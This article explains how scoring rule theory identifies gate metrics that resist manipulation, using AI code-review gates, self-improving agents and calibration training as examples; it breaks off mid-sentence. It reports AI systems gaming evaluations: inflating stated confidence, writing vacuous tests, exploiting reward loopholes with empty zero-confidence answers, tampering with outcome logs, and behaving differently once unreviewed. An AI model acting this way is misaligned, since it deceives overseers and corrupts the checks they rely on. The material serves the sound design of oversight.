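# Choosing gate metrics that resist manipulation: what scoring rule theory shows

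## Gate metrics and the incentive to distort

A gate metric is a measured number used to decide whether to accept or reject something. Regulators use trial results to decide whether to approve a drug, and AI developers use safety benchmark scores to decide whether to release a model. Whoever produces the outputs being measured usually benefits from acceptance, and so has an incentive to distort those outputs to improve the number. Scoring rule theory, a branch of statistics, identifies the metrics that remove this incentive when the outputs are probabilities.

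Scoring rule theory began with a three-page paper from the U.S. Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's rating than to work out the weather. He proposed a score that gave them no reason to do so. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), I. J. Good's logarithmic score followed in 1952, John McCarthy first stated the general requirement clearly in 1956, and Leonard Savage made such scores a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971. McCarthy (1981) later wrote in a letter that his problem was how to pay a weatherman so that "he will tell you his actual subjective probabilities".

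Many gates now run with no person involved. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern in self-improving AI, in which an agent proposes a change to its own code, prompt or weights, and a test suite, reward model or automated reviewer must return a verdict. In one example from *Infinity Machine* (2026), an account of a self-improving research agent, a gate took 57 minutes and $8.22 to compare a revised version of the agent with the version in use. The revision scored 0.944 against 0.927 on one set of tasks (higher is better), and both versions scored the maximum of 1.000 on a held-out set. The gate rejected the revision because it cost 2.02 times as much to run, above the limit of 1.5 times.

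### A model that vouches for its own code

For example, a model might write code changes for a company and state the probability that each change is correct, say 0.8. Tests, reviewers and some weeks of use then establish whether the change was correct. A gate uses the stated probabilities and the later outcomes to determine whether the model may merge its changes into the company's software before any human has read them.

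The *agent* is whoever produces the outputs that the gate measures and gains from the gate's decision. Here the agent is the model, but elsewhere it may be a developer, a forecaster or a drug firm. A model gains in this sense if training, or a developer who keeps the versions that pass, favors outputs that pass, whether or not the model wants to pass. The agent's *report* is what it submits for scoring, here the number 0.8. The *outcome* is what turns out to be true, here 1 if the change is correct and 0 if it isn't.

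A *score* is a penalty computed from the report and the outcome, so lower is better. The Brier score, in its modern form, is the squared difference between the two. A report of 0.8 earns 0.04 if the change is correct and 0.64 if it is not. Some of the literature uses the opposite convention, including Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), in which the forecaster maximizes the score. Flipping the sign converts between the two conventions.

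The example is close to real practice. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. A second agent, built on the same underlying model, then read each proposed patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. A company could use these estimates to accept high-scoring patches automatically and send the rest to human reviewers. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which succeeded on 35% of tasks; 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded on 22%; and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 27%. Newer models have since replaced all three, but such a gate would risk accepting faulty patches, since 62% of the estimates for failing attempts, across all the models and methods in the study, were 70% or higher.

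Nobody in that experiment rewarded the agents for large numbers, so the gap is evidence of error. Distortion is a separate problem that would add to the error. A scoring rule can remove an incentive to misreport, and it will penalize an agent for lacking knowledge, but it can't supply that knowledge.

Meta already lets software approve some code changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. When RADAR judges a change individually, a language model reads the code and must reach a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and every edit must be in a category that Meta regards as safe. A separate model's risk score must also fall below a threshold. Meta looks at outcomes too. Each set of standing instructions for its code-writing agent needs a 60-day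 record with no production incidents and few reversals before its changes qualify. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, but this comparison favors the gate because RADAR takes on low-risk changes by design.

### Distributions, expected values and base rates

A *probability distribution* assigns a probability to each possible outcome, with the probabilities adding up to 1. For a single code change, the two probabilities are 0.8 for correct and 0.2 for incorrect, and either one is enough to convey the distribution. A forecast of how many tests out of twenty will fail needs a probability for each count from zero to twenty.

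The *expected value* of a quantity is its average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the model reports 0.8 and the chance that the change is correct really is 0.8. Its expected Brier score is then

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

The average score approaches 0.16 over a long run of such changes, though no single change earns that score. The guarantees of scoring rule theory concern expected values, so an agent that distorts a report may still score better by chance on any one case.

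The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which an outcome occurs. In Brier's worked example it rained on three occasions out of ten, a base rate of 0.3. A forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart does best to write 0.3 every time, which gives an average score of 0.21. Writing 0.2 every time gives 0.22. (Brier printed 0.42 and 0.44 because his original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2.) The GPT-5.2-Codex patches have a base rate of 0.35, so a reviewer that wrote 0.35 on every patch without opening it would average about 0.23, and any reviewer worth consulting has to score lower than that.

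Here, an agent's *belief* means the probability that best sums up the information it has. The mathematics doesn't depend on whether a model has beliefs in any richer sense.

### Why tracking quality is not enough

A metric that tracks quality across existing systems can stop tracking it once it becomes a gate. In the running example, the crudest gate metric is the average probability that a model states. Among models built with no gate in view, this average might closely track the share of correct changes, so checking that better models get better scores would not reveal a problem. But if the company then lets any model averaging above 0.9 act alone, a model whose changes are right 60% of the time can pass by stating 0.95 for every change, without writing any better code.

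The correlation was real, but it held for *passive* systems, whose reports did not depend on how they would affect the gate's decision. Once training or selection favors reports for their effect on that decision, the old data no longer describe the systems being evaluated.

EvoMap, an exchange where AI agents publish reusable instructions for one another, has a metric of this kind. *Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 1.5 million of its entries. The exchange computes a quality index for each entry and promotes only those that score at least 25, so other agents don't see the rest. In the official formula, the largest weight, 35%, goes to data that the publishing agent supplies about its own entry, such as a claimed success rate. This self-reported component correlates with reuse, but it is trivial to inflate because the exchange does not verify the claims, and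 publishers earn credits when their entries are promoted. The exchange promoted 75% of entries, while other agents never used 98% of them. Promotion was therefore a poor indicator of an entry's usefulness. These figures don't measure how much inflation took place, because many entries were too specialized for anyone else to need, and the index itself may steer agents toward the entries it favors.

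Combining several measures into one number does not remove the incentive to distort. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, includes a composite score and a warning against optimizing it directly. One term rewards an agent for considering alternatives, so an agent could list junk alternatives to offset the penalty for overclaiming. Another term penalizes cost, which an agent could reduce by stopping early.

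Moser and colleagues compare a true measure of an agent's quality, which may be impossible to compute, with a bounded measure that a gate can compute within a fixed budget. They construct a sequence of self-updates in which every step raises the bounded measure and lowers the true one, so a gate that checks only the bounded measure accepts each update even though the agent gets worse. They prove that this can happen but don't estimate how often it does.

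A gate metric has to give the agent its best expected score when it reports its true belief, whatever that belief is. This is a different test from correlation. It holds the agent's information fixed and allows any report. A metric that passes is a *proper* scoring rule, so distorting the report can't raise the agent's expected score. The average stated probability fails because the best report is 1 whatever the agent believes.

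### What an agent may control

This test varies only the report. Real agents often also control which cases count, how often they try, and what happens after they report.

A model can improve its score by choosing easy cases. The model in the running example could send only trivial changes through the gate, leave the hard ones to its human colleagues, and honestly state 0.97 each time. Its Brier score would be excellent, but the company would learn nothing about the hard changes it plans to hand over. An agent that writes its own tests can similarly make them too easy. On EvoMap, more than 84% of approved entries had passed with vacuous tests, such as a command that only prints a line of text. Agents can also write bad tests without trying to game the gate. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to software stage by stage, found that only 52.7% of the stages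 that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. After a failed stage, the figure was 24.5%.

An agent can also exploit luck by making repeated attempts. If a gate passes a worthless candidate 5% of the time by chance, an agent with twenty independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting one through. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (2026) analyzes an agent that keeps proposing new versions of itself against a reused benchmark. In the paper's model, the agent can change its performance on particular tasks without changing its average over all possible tasks, and it sees only the gate's past decisions. Even so, the probability of a false promotion, in which the gate accepts a candidate no better than the one it replaces, tends to one unless the gate's thresholds keep up with a level that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

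A model can also improve its score by changing the outcome it predicted. After reporting a 0.95 probability that a change works, it can spend extra hours making sure that it does. After reporting 0.05, it can leave the bug in. Both reports would score well, but the company would welcome only the first behavior. Moser and colleagues construct an extreme case, a candidate program that contains a copy of the gate. The program runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Any gate that always returns a verdict must therefore be wrong about this program. The theorem covers gates that have to judge every possible program with no limit on running time, and ordinary gates have an easier task. But ordinary models can also behave differently depending on the verdict, for example by working carefully under review and carelessly once they may act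 alone.

A scoring rule governs only the agent's report. It treats the case, the number of attempts and the outcome as fixed, and makes truthful reporting the agent's best policy. This holds only while the agent cares about the score itself, and a pass mark makes it care about passing instead.

### Tampering with the grader

Every scoring rule also relies on the recorded outcome being the real one. A model that can edit the company's log of test results can report a probability of 1, write 1 in the log, and get a Brier score of zero, the best possible. It would also get the best score under the logarithmic rule, or any other rule that gives its best score to a confident report that comes true. Changing the formula doesn't help, because the score depends only on the report and the recorded outcome. This is a security problem, and the remedies are to separate the agent from the grader and restrict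 write access.

Several practitioners have concluded that a system under evaluation should not control its own evaluation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that acceptance needs evidence verified by an outside system, because an agent's submission and its self-assessment both come from the process under evaluation. Meta excludes sets of agent instructions from automatic merging if their names contain certain keywords, including "test", so that agents do not alter the test infrastructure without human oversight. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) prohibits the component that proposes improvements from editing its own acceptance criteria, and confirms that this rule holds for all 72 inputs the gate can receive. That check covers only the gate's decision logic, so the machine that stores the test results needs separate protection.

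## How a proper scoring rule makes the truthful report the best one

Suppose the company has secured its log of outcomes, so the model can change only the probability it reports. The scoring formula then determines whether the model gains by misreporting that probability.

Let p be the model's belief that a code change is correct and r the probability it reports. A scoring rule is *proper* if, for every belief p, no report has a lower expected score than r = p. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected score. A gate needs a strictly proper rule. A rule that gives every report a score of zero is proper, but it gives the truthful report no advantage over any other.

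### Three candidate scores

Under the Brier score, an agent with belief p expects a penalty of (1 − r)² with probability p and a penalty of r² with probability 1 − p. Its expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (p − r)².

The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The other term, p(1 − p), comes from the uncertainty of the outcome, and no report can reduce it. If the agent's probability p is 0.7, a truthful report has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 adds 0.04, for a total of 0.25, and reporting 1 adds 0.09, for a total of 0.30.

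The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. Its expected value is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). This falls as r rises to p and increases after that, so the log score is also strictly proper.

Absolute error, |r − y| for a report r and an outcome y of 0 or 1, does not always make the truthful report the best one. If an agent believes the outcome will be 1 with probability p, its expected error is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r. This is a straight line in r, so the agent minimizes it by reporting 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 if p is below 0.5.

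Expected scores for an agent that believes 0.7:

| Report | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

A gate that used average absolute error would reward a model for claiming to be certain that a change would work whenever the change was more likely than not to work.

### The curve behind every proper score

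Each report r earns a score of S(r, 1) if the change turns out to be correct and S(r, 0) if it doesn't. An agent with belief p therefore expects a score of pS(r, 1) + (1 − p)S(r, 0), which is linear in p for a fixed report. On a graph of expected score against belief, each report is a straight line, and the agent wants the line that is lowest at its own belief.

Let H(p) be the expected score of an honest agent with belief p. If the rule is proper, the line for report r touches the curve H at p = r and never passes below it. H therefore lies on or below all of its tangent lines, which means it is *concave*, like an arch. For the Brier score, H(p) = p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and reaches 0.25 at p = 0.5.

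The construction also works in reverse. Take any smooth concave curve H, draw its tangent at r, and use the heights of that tangent at p = 1 and p = 0 as the two scores:

S(r, 1) = H(r) + (1 − r)H′(r) and S(r, 0) = H(r) − rH′(r),

where H′ is the slope of the curve. Starting from r(1 − r), whose slope is 1 − 2r, these formulas give back (1 − r)² and r².

Under some technical conditions, every proper score arises in this way, and the strictly proper ones come from curves with no straight stretches. Along a straight stretch the tangents coincide, so an agent whose belief lies there is indifferent between several reports. McCarthy and Savage proved this characterization for finite sets of outcomes, and Waghmare and Ziegel credit Gneiting and Raftery with the general version. Authors who treat higher scores as better turn the curve upside down, so they state the theorem for *convex* functions.

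The cost of misreporting is the vertical gap between the tangent at r and the curve at p:

H(r) + (p − r)H′(r) − H(p).

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score, it is (p − r)². For the log score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)). An agent that believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 has a log score gap of about 0.15.

The arch shape also means that more information improves an honest agent's expected score. A model that cannot tell the changes apart and reports 0.7 for each has an expected Brier score of 0.21. If reading the code lets it sort the changes into two equal groups with success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, its expected score improves to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25.

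### Choosing among proper scores

Truthful reporting gives the best expected result under every strictly proper score, but different scores penalize errors differently. They can therefore rank imperfect forecasts differently, as Hu and Kash (2025) explain in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*. Suppose 95% of changes are correct, and one model always says 0.80 while another always says 0.999. Compared with reporting 0.95, the first model's forecast adds 0.0225 to the expected Brier penalty and the second's adds 0.0024, so the second model ranks better. Under the log score, the added penalties are 0.09 and 0.15, so the first model ranks better. A company that plans to stop reviewing changes should worry more about the second model, which puts the risk of failure at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 20.

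A third common choice is the spherical score. It divides the probability given to what happened by √(r² + (1 − r)²) and reverses the sign. Adding 1, which doesn't affect incentives, makes it run from 0 to 1. The three scores treat confident errors very differently:

| Probability stated for a change that then failed | Brier score | Log score | Spherical score plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
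| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | 9.21 | 1.00 |

The Brier and spherical scores are bounded, so no single case can dominate an average over hundreds of cases. But they barely distinguish between degrees of near-certainty. Suppose a model estimates that a change has a 1 in 100 chance of failing but reports 1 in 1,000. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is smaller than for reporting 0.71 when the estimate is 0.70. Under the log score, it is nearly 60 times as large as the penalty for reporting 0.71. The log score therefore suits gates where rare failures matter most.

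The log score is unbounded, so a single report of 1 for a change that fails makes the average infinite, however good the other reports were. Capping the penalty prevents this but makes the rule improper. With a cap of 6.9, roughly the penalty for a mistaken 0.999, an agent that believes 0.998 has an expected penalty of 0.0144 if it reports 0.998 and only 0.0138 if it reports 1. A better fix is to limit the reports, for example by treating anything above 0.999 as 0.999. The rule stays proper, although agents with more extreme beliefs no longer have a reason to state them exactly.

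Every smooth proper score also gives only a weak incentive to avoid small exaggerations, because the expected score is nearly flat around the truthful report. Under the Brier score, overstating a probability by 0.05 worsens the expected score by only 0.0025 per case, so even a slight incentive to report a higher number can outweigh the score. Such exaggeration is also hard to detect. If a model's changes succeed 70% of the time and it always reports 0.75, the company would need about 1,300 outcomes before the average penalty reached twice its standard error. Multiplying all the scores by ten wouldn't make detection easier, because the noise would grow by the same factor.

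### Cross-entropy, perplexity and bits per byte

The log score is the main measure of how well language models predict text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Its cross-entropy loss is the average log score over the tokens that came next, as Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026) note in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*. Pretraining minimizes this loss, so it rewards a model for matching the true frequencies of the next token. Pretraining doesn't directly score what the model later says about its own confidence.

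*Perplexity* is the exponential of the cross-entropy. *Bits per byte* is the total log loss in base 2 divided by the length of the text in bytes, which allows comparisons between models that split text into different tokens. If a model gives probability 0.25 to each token that occurs, its cross-entropy is 1.39 nats, or 2 bits, per token, and its perplexity is 4. If each token is four bytes long, the model scores 0.5 bits per byte.

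On a fixed text, ranking models by perplexity is the same as ranking them by average log score. But a gate that computed a perplexity for each short text and then averaged the results would not be proper. In the extreme case of a single yes-or-no prediction, the perplexity is 1 divided by the probability given to what happened, so an agent that believes the probability is 0.7 minimizes its expected perplexity by reporting about 0.60. A gate should average the log scores first and take the exponential last, if at all.

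### Language models trained on a proper score

Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives the model no reason to state its uncertainty. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked a model for an answer and its confidence in it, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

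On HotpotQA, the model trained with the Brier term answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for the model trained with the ordinary reward. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across ten confidence bands, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary model. On six other datasets the errors were 0.21 and 0.46, so the Brier model was much better calibrated than the ordinary one but still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions. Telling the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence only reduced its HotpotQA error from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from training.

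The ordinary reward never scored confidence, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of propriety. Cases where the formula had a loophole are better evidence that models respond to the exact formula. A proper score makes honesty optimal for a fixed event, but here the model also chose the answer whose correctness it was predicting. Under the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a perfect score. When Damani and colleagues continued training the ordinary model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero and it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When they applied the same reward only to the part of the output that analyzed and stated the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08.

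The combined reward removes the incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. An honest model whose answer has probability p of being correct expects p − p(1 − p) = p², so better answers always earn more. Replacing the Brier score with the log score brings the incentive back, because the honest model's expected reward is negative whenever p is below about 0.65, while the deliberately wrong answer earns exactly 0. Damani and colleagues tested this in a toy task, in which a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicted the next one. With the log score, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. With the Brier score, it made real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log score did not fall into this behavior, and it answered 59.5% of questions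 correctly.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found models selectively exploiting such loopholes on practical datasets. They also worked out which proper rewards are safe. At the lowest confidence, a correct answer must score at least as high as a wrong one. The log score fails this condition because its penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the model's confidence approaches zero. Unlimited penalties for confident errors don't violate the condition. One of their safe rewards gives c for a correct answer with confidence c, and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

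Some of these rewards penalize overconfidence more than equal underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Tan and colleagues found that trained models tended to err in the direction that was penalized less, even though honest reporting was optimal under every strictly proper reward in the comparison. The designer of a safety gate can use this by choosing a score that penalizes overconfidence more.

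Other training methods have kept the Brier score. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies it to the probability a model gives each possible statement of confidence, and *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the combined reward and adds confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

Announcing a scoring rule in a prompt is a much weaker intervention than training on it, because the model may have no incentive to improve its score. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) consider it difficult to give a prompted model credible incentives, so in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* they checked stated probabilities against behavior instead. They asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected all the relevant information the model had, also seeing the decision would not improve a prediction of the true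 diagnosis. The decisions did contain extra information, though only a little for the strongest models.

### People who see the payoffs

Economists pay people according to proper scores to find out what they believe. In early versions, the score set the amount of money paid, which makes truthful reporting the best choice only if people care about average earnings and not about risk. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, instead let the score determine the chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should then tell the truth, whatever their attitude to risk.

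Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the students knew the probability of red, for example 8 in 10. Their first task was to report that probability, so the experimenters knew the honest answer. A report of q gave a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. The experimenters told every student that accurate reports would maximize the chance of winning, but only some students saw the numerical payoffs.

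Seeing the payoffs made the students less truthful. Students who saw them gave false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for students who did not. When the true probability was not 0.5, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. Many of the false reports were between the true probability and 0.5. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed this bias toward the center in the original data.

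The payoffs made false reports tempting. With a true probability of 0.8, an honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. A report of 0.7 changes these to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. The student gives up one percentage point overall for a much better chance if the urn is blue. A report of 0.5 guarantees a 75% chance whichever urn it is, and several students wrote afterwards that they had chosen it for that reason. Difficulty with arithmetic was part of the problem, since a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false reports to 32.5%. That was still well above the rate among students who saw no payoffs.

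Elaborate incentives may not be worth their complexity with human forecasters. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, describes an online comparison in which payment schemes that in theory encourage truthful reports did not always produce better data than asking people without paying for accuracy. The designer of a gate for human forecasters could use a proper score, tell them that honesty is their best policy, and leave out the payoff table. The benefit of leaving it out may not last, however. In another version of the Pittsburgh experiment, students learned their chances of winning only after each round, and the rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

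## Accuracy, F1, AUC and other metrics that reward distortion

In March 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the U.S. Army Signal Corps, began issuing tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. For each district he declared conditions favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually twice a day. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results of the first three months in a table:

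| Finley's forecast | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

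Finley's forecasts contained information. Tornadoes followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and fewer than 1% of the others. But his tornado forecasts were wrong more often than right, so each one lowered his expected accuracy. If the Signal Corps had promoted forecasters based on accuracy, Finley's best policy would have been never to forecast a tornado.

Several critics proposed replacements within six months. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast, 28 out of 51, and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley had raised a false alarm, 72 out of 2,752. Finley scores 0.523 on this measure, and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores 0. But Peirce's measure rewards forecasting a tornado whenever the chance of one is above 1.8%, the base rate in Finley's data, because an extra forecast adds 1/51 to the score if a tornado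 comes and subtracts only 1/2,752 if none does. Nobody decided that a 2% chance justifies a warning, and the cutoff would rise if tornadoes became more common.

### Accuracy and exaggerated probabilities

To compute accuracy from probability reports, evaluators usually treat anything above 0.5 as a "yes" and anything below it as a "no". The resulting error rate is proper but not strictly proper, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*. An agent that believes the probability is 0.6 maximizes its expected accuracy by reporting 0.6, but it does equally well by reporting 0.51 or 0.99, because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 the report falls.

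Accuracy therefore doesn't reward exaggeration as absolute error does, but it doesn't penalize it either. The gate itself often creates an incentive to exaggerate. If a company merges any code change that the model gives at least a 0.9 probability of working, the model can get more changes merged by reporting 0.9 for every change it estimates is more likely than not to work, and its accuracy stays the same.

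Accuracy can miss large differences between forecasters. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared several forecasters of solar flares, including the Korean Space Weather Agency and Trinity College Dublin. The Korean forecasts were on the wrong side of 0.5 in 27.3% of cases and the Dublin forecasts in 27.5%, so the two look equally good by accuracy. But the average log score was 0.59 for Dublin and infinite for the Korean agency, because the agency had at least once given a probability of zero to what then happened.

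### F1 and a cutoff that nobody chose

Evaluators often replace accuracy with F1 when the cases of interest are rare. F1 combines *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are real positives, with *recall*, the share of real positives that the agent flagged. It is their harmonic mean, which works out as

F1 = 2 × (positives flagged) / (all cases flagged + all positives).

Higher is better. Finley's tornado forecasts have an F1 of 56/151, or 0.37, and never forecasting a tornado has an F1 of 0.

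Suppose a model has to flag faulty code changes, and it assigns an unflagged change a probability p of being faulty. Flagging that change adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, on average, 2p to the numerator. In a large data set, this raises the expected F1 only if 2p is greater than the F1 the model already has. The probability cutoff that maximizes expected F1 is therefore half the highest F1 the model can achieve.

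The best answer about one change therefore depends on all the others. Suppose a change has a 0.3 chance of being faulty. If the other changes are easy to judge and the model can reach an F1 of 0.9, the cutoff is 0.45 and the model should leave this change unflagged. If the others are hard and the best possible F1 is 0.4, the cutoff falls to 0.2 and the model should flag it. The model gives the change the same probability of being faulty in both cases, so the company can't tell from its answer whether that probability is above any particular level.

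F1 also rewards flagging every change when the model can't distinguish faulty changes from sound ones. If 30% of changes are faulty, flagging a random half of all changes gives an F1 of about 0.38, while flagging every change gives 0.46. The result also depends on which class the evaluator calls positive. If the company had counted sound changes as the positives, the same model could have scored 0.82 by calling every change sound.

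### Putting a price on each kind of error

*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2023) advises analysts to decide first what they want a model to predict, and then to choose a score that makes the true value of that quantity the best report. If the company wants a yes-or-no prediction, it can choose such a score by stating what each type of error costs.

If accepting a faulty change is nine times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the company could penalize the model 0.9 for the first error and 0.1 for the second. If the model gives a change probability p of being sound, its expected penalty is 0.9(1 − p) for accepting and 0.1p for rejecting, so accepting is better exactly when p is above 0.9. In general, penalties of θ and 1 − θ put the cutoff at θ, whatever the other cases in the data set are. Accuracy is the special case in which both errors have the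 same penalty, so θ is 0.5.

Each such loss elicits one honest answer, to the question of whether the probability is above θ. A reported probability answers this question for every θ at once: a report of 0.7 means "yes" at each threshold below 0.7 and "no" at each threshold above it. The company can therefore charge the model for its mistakes at all the thresholds together. Suppose the charges are 2θ for accepting a faulty change and 2(1 − θ) for rejecting a sound one. If the model reports r and the change is sound, the model was wrong at every threshold between r and 1, and its total charge is

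∫ᵣ¹ 2(1 − θ) dθ = (1 − r)².

If the change is faulty, the model was wrong at every threshold between 0 and r, and the total is

∫₀ʳ 2θ dθ = r².

These are the two Brier scores. A report's Brier score is the total loss from using it in every possible accept-or-reject decision, with every threshold weighted equally.

Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted sum of these single-threshold losses. The score is strictly proper if practically every threshold has some weight, because then any change in the reported probability changes the decision at a threshold that has weight. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) traces an earlier version of the result to Shuford and colleagues.

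Proper scores can rank forecasters differently because they weight thresholds differently. The log score weights each threshold in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as a threshold of 0.5. The economist Reinhard Selten found this unacceptable because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something extremely improbable commits "an unforgivable sin" if it happens. Whether that is too harsh depends on how much harm rare failures do.

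Ehm and colleagues suggested in 2016 that evaluators plot the average loss at every threshold before choosing any weights. They called the result a Murphy curve. Its height at 0.5 is the error rate, and the area under it is the average Brier score. A forecaster whose curve is lower everywhere has the better average under every proper score. In the solar flare comparison, the curve for the U.S. agency NOAA was lower everywhere than the Korean agency's. If the curves cross, the gate's designer has to decide which thresholds matter.

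For medical models, Flores and colleagues recommend averaging only over the range of conditions that doctors expect to meet. A gate could do the same by putting weight only on thresholds between, say, 0.8 and 0.99. The score would still be proper, but a model whose actual estimate was 0.3 would score the same if it reported 0.7.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most language model benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right averages 0.05 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for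 "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but its grading guide could rank such a reply below an answer with factual errors.

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave wrong answers more than three times as often. With instructions to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was right on 21.8% of the questions and o4-mini on 20.2%. o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more often.

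The remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, while a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. To make answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence, the penalty has to be 1 point. For 75% it is 3 points, and for 90% it is 9. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use an equivalent version that gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

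Apart from a term that depends only on whether the model's answer would be correct, this is the single-threshold loss, which elicits whether the model's confidence is above t. Abstentions must count as zeros in the average, since a model could otherwise raise its average by skipping questions.

The right value of the confidence threshold t depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up load limit for an elevator could kill someone. If a benchmark applies a penalty without announcing it, a model can lose points by being more cautious or bolder than the benchmark's designers intended. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating a scoring rule in each question. They concede that real users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so good performance under a stated rule may not carry over to ordinary use.

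They also examined how the scoring rule affects a developer's choices. Their test case was a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers the question twice and replies "I don't know" if the two answers disagree. They tried it on four leading models of the time:

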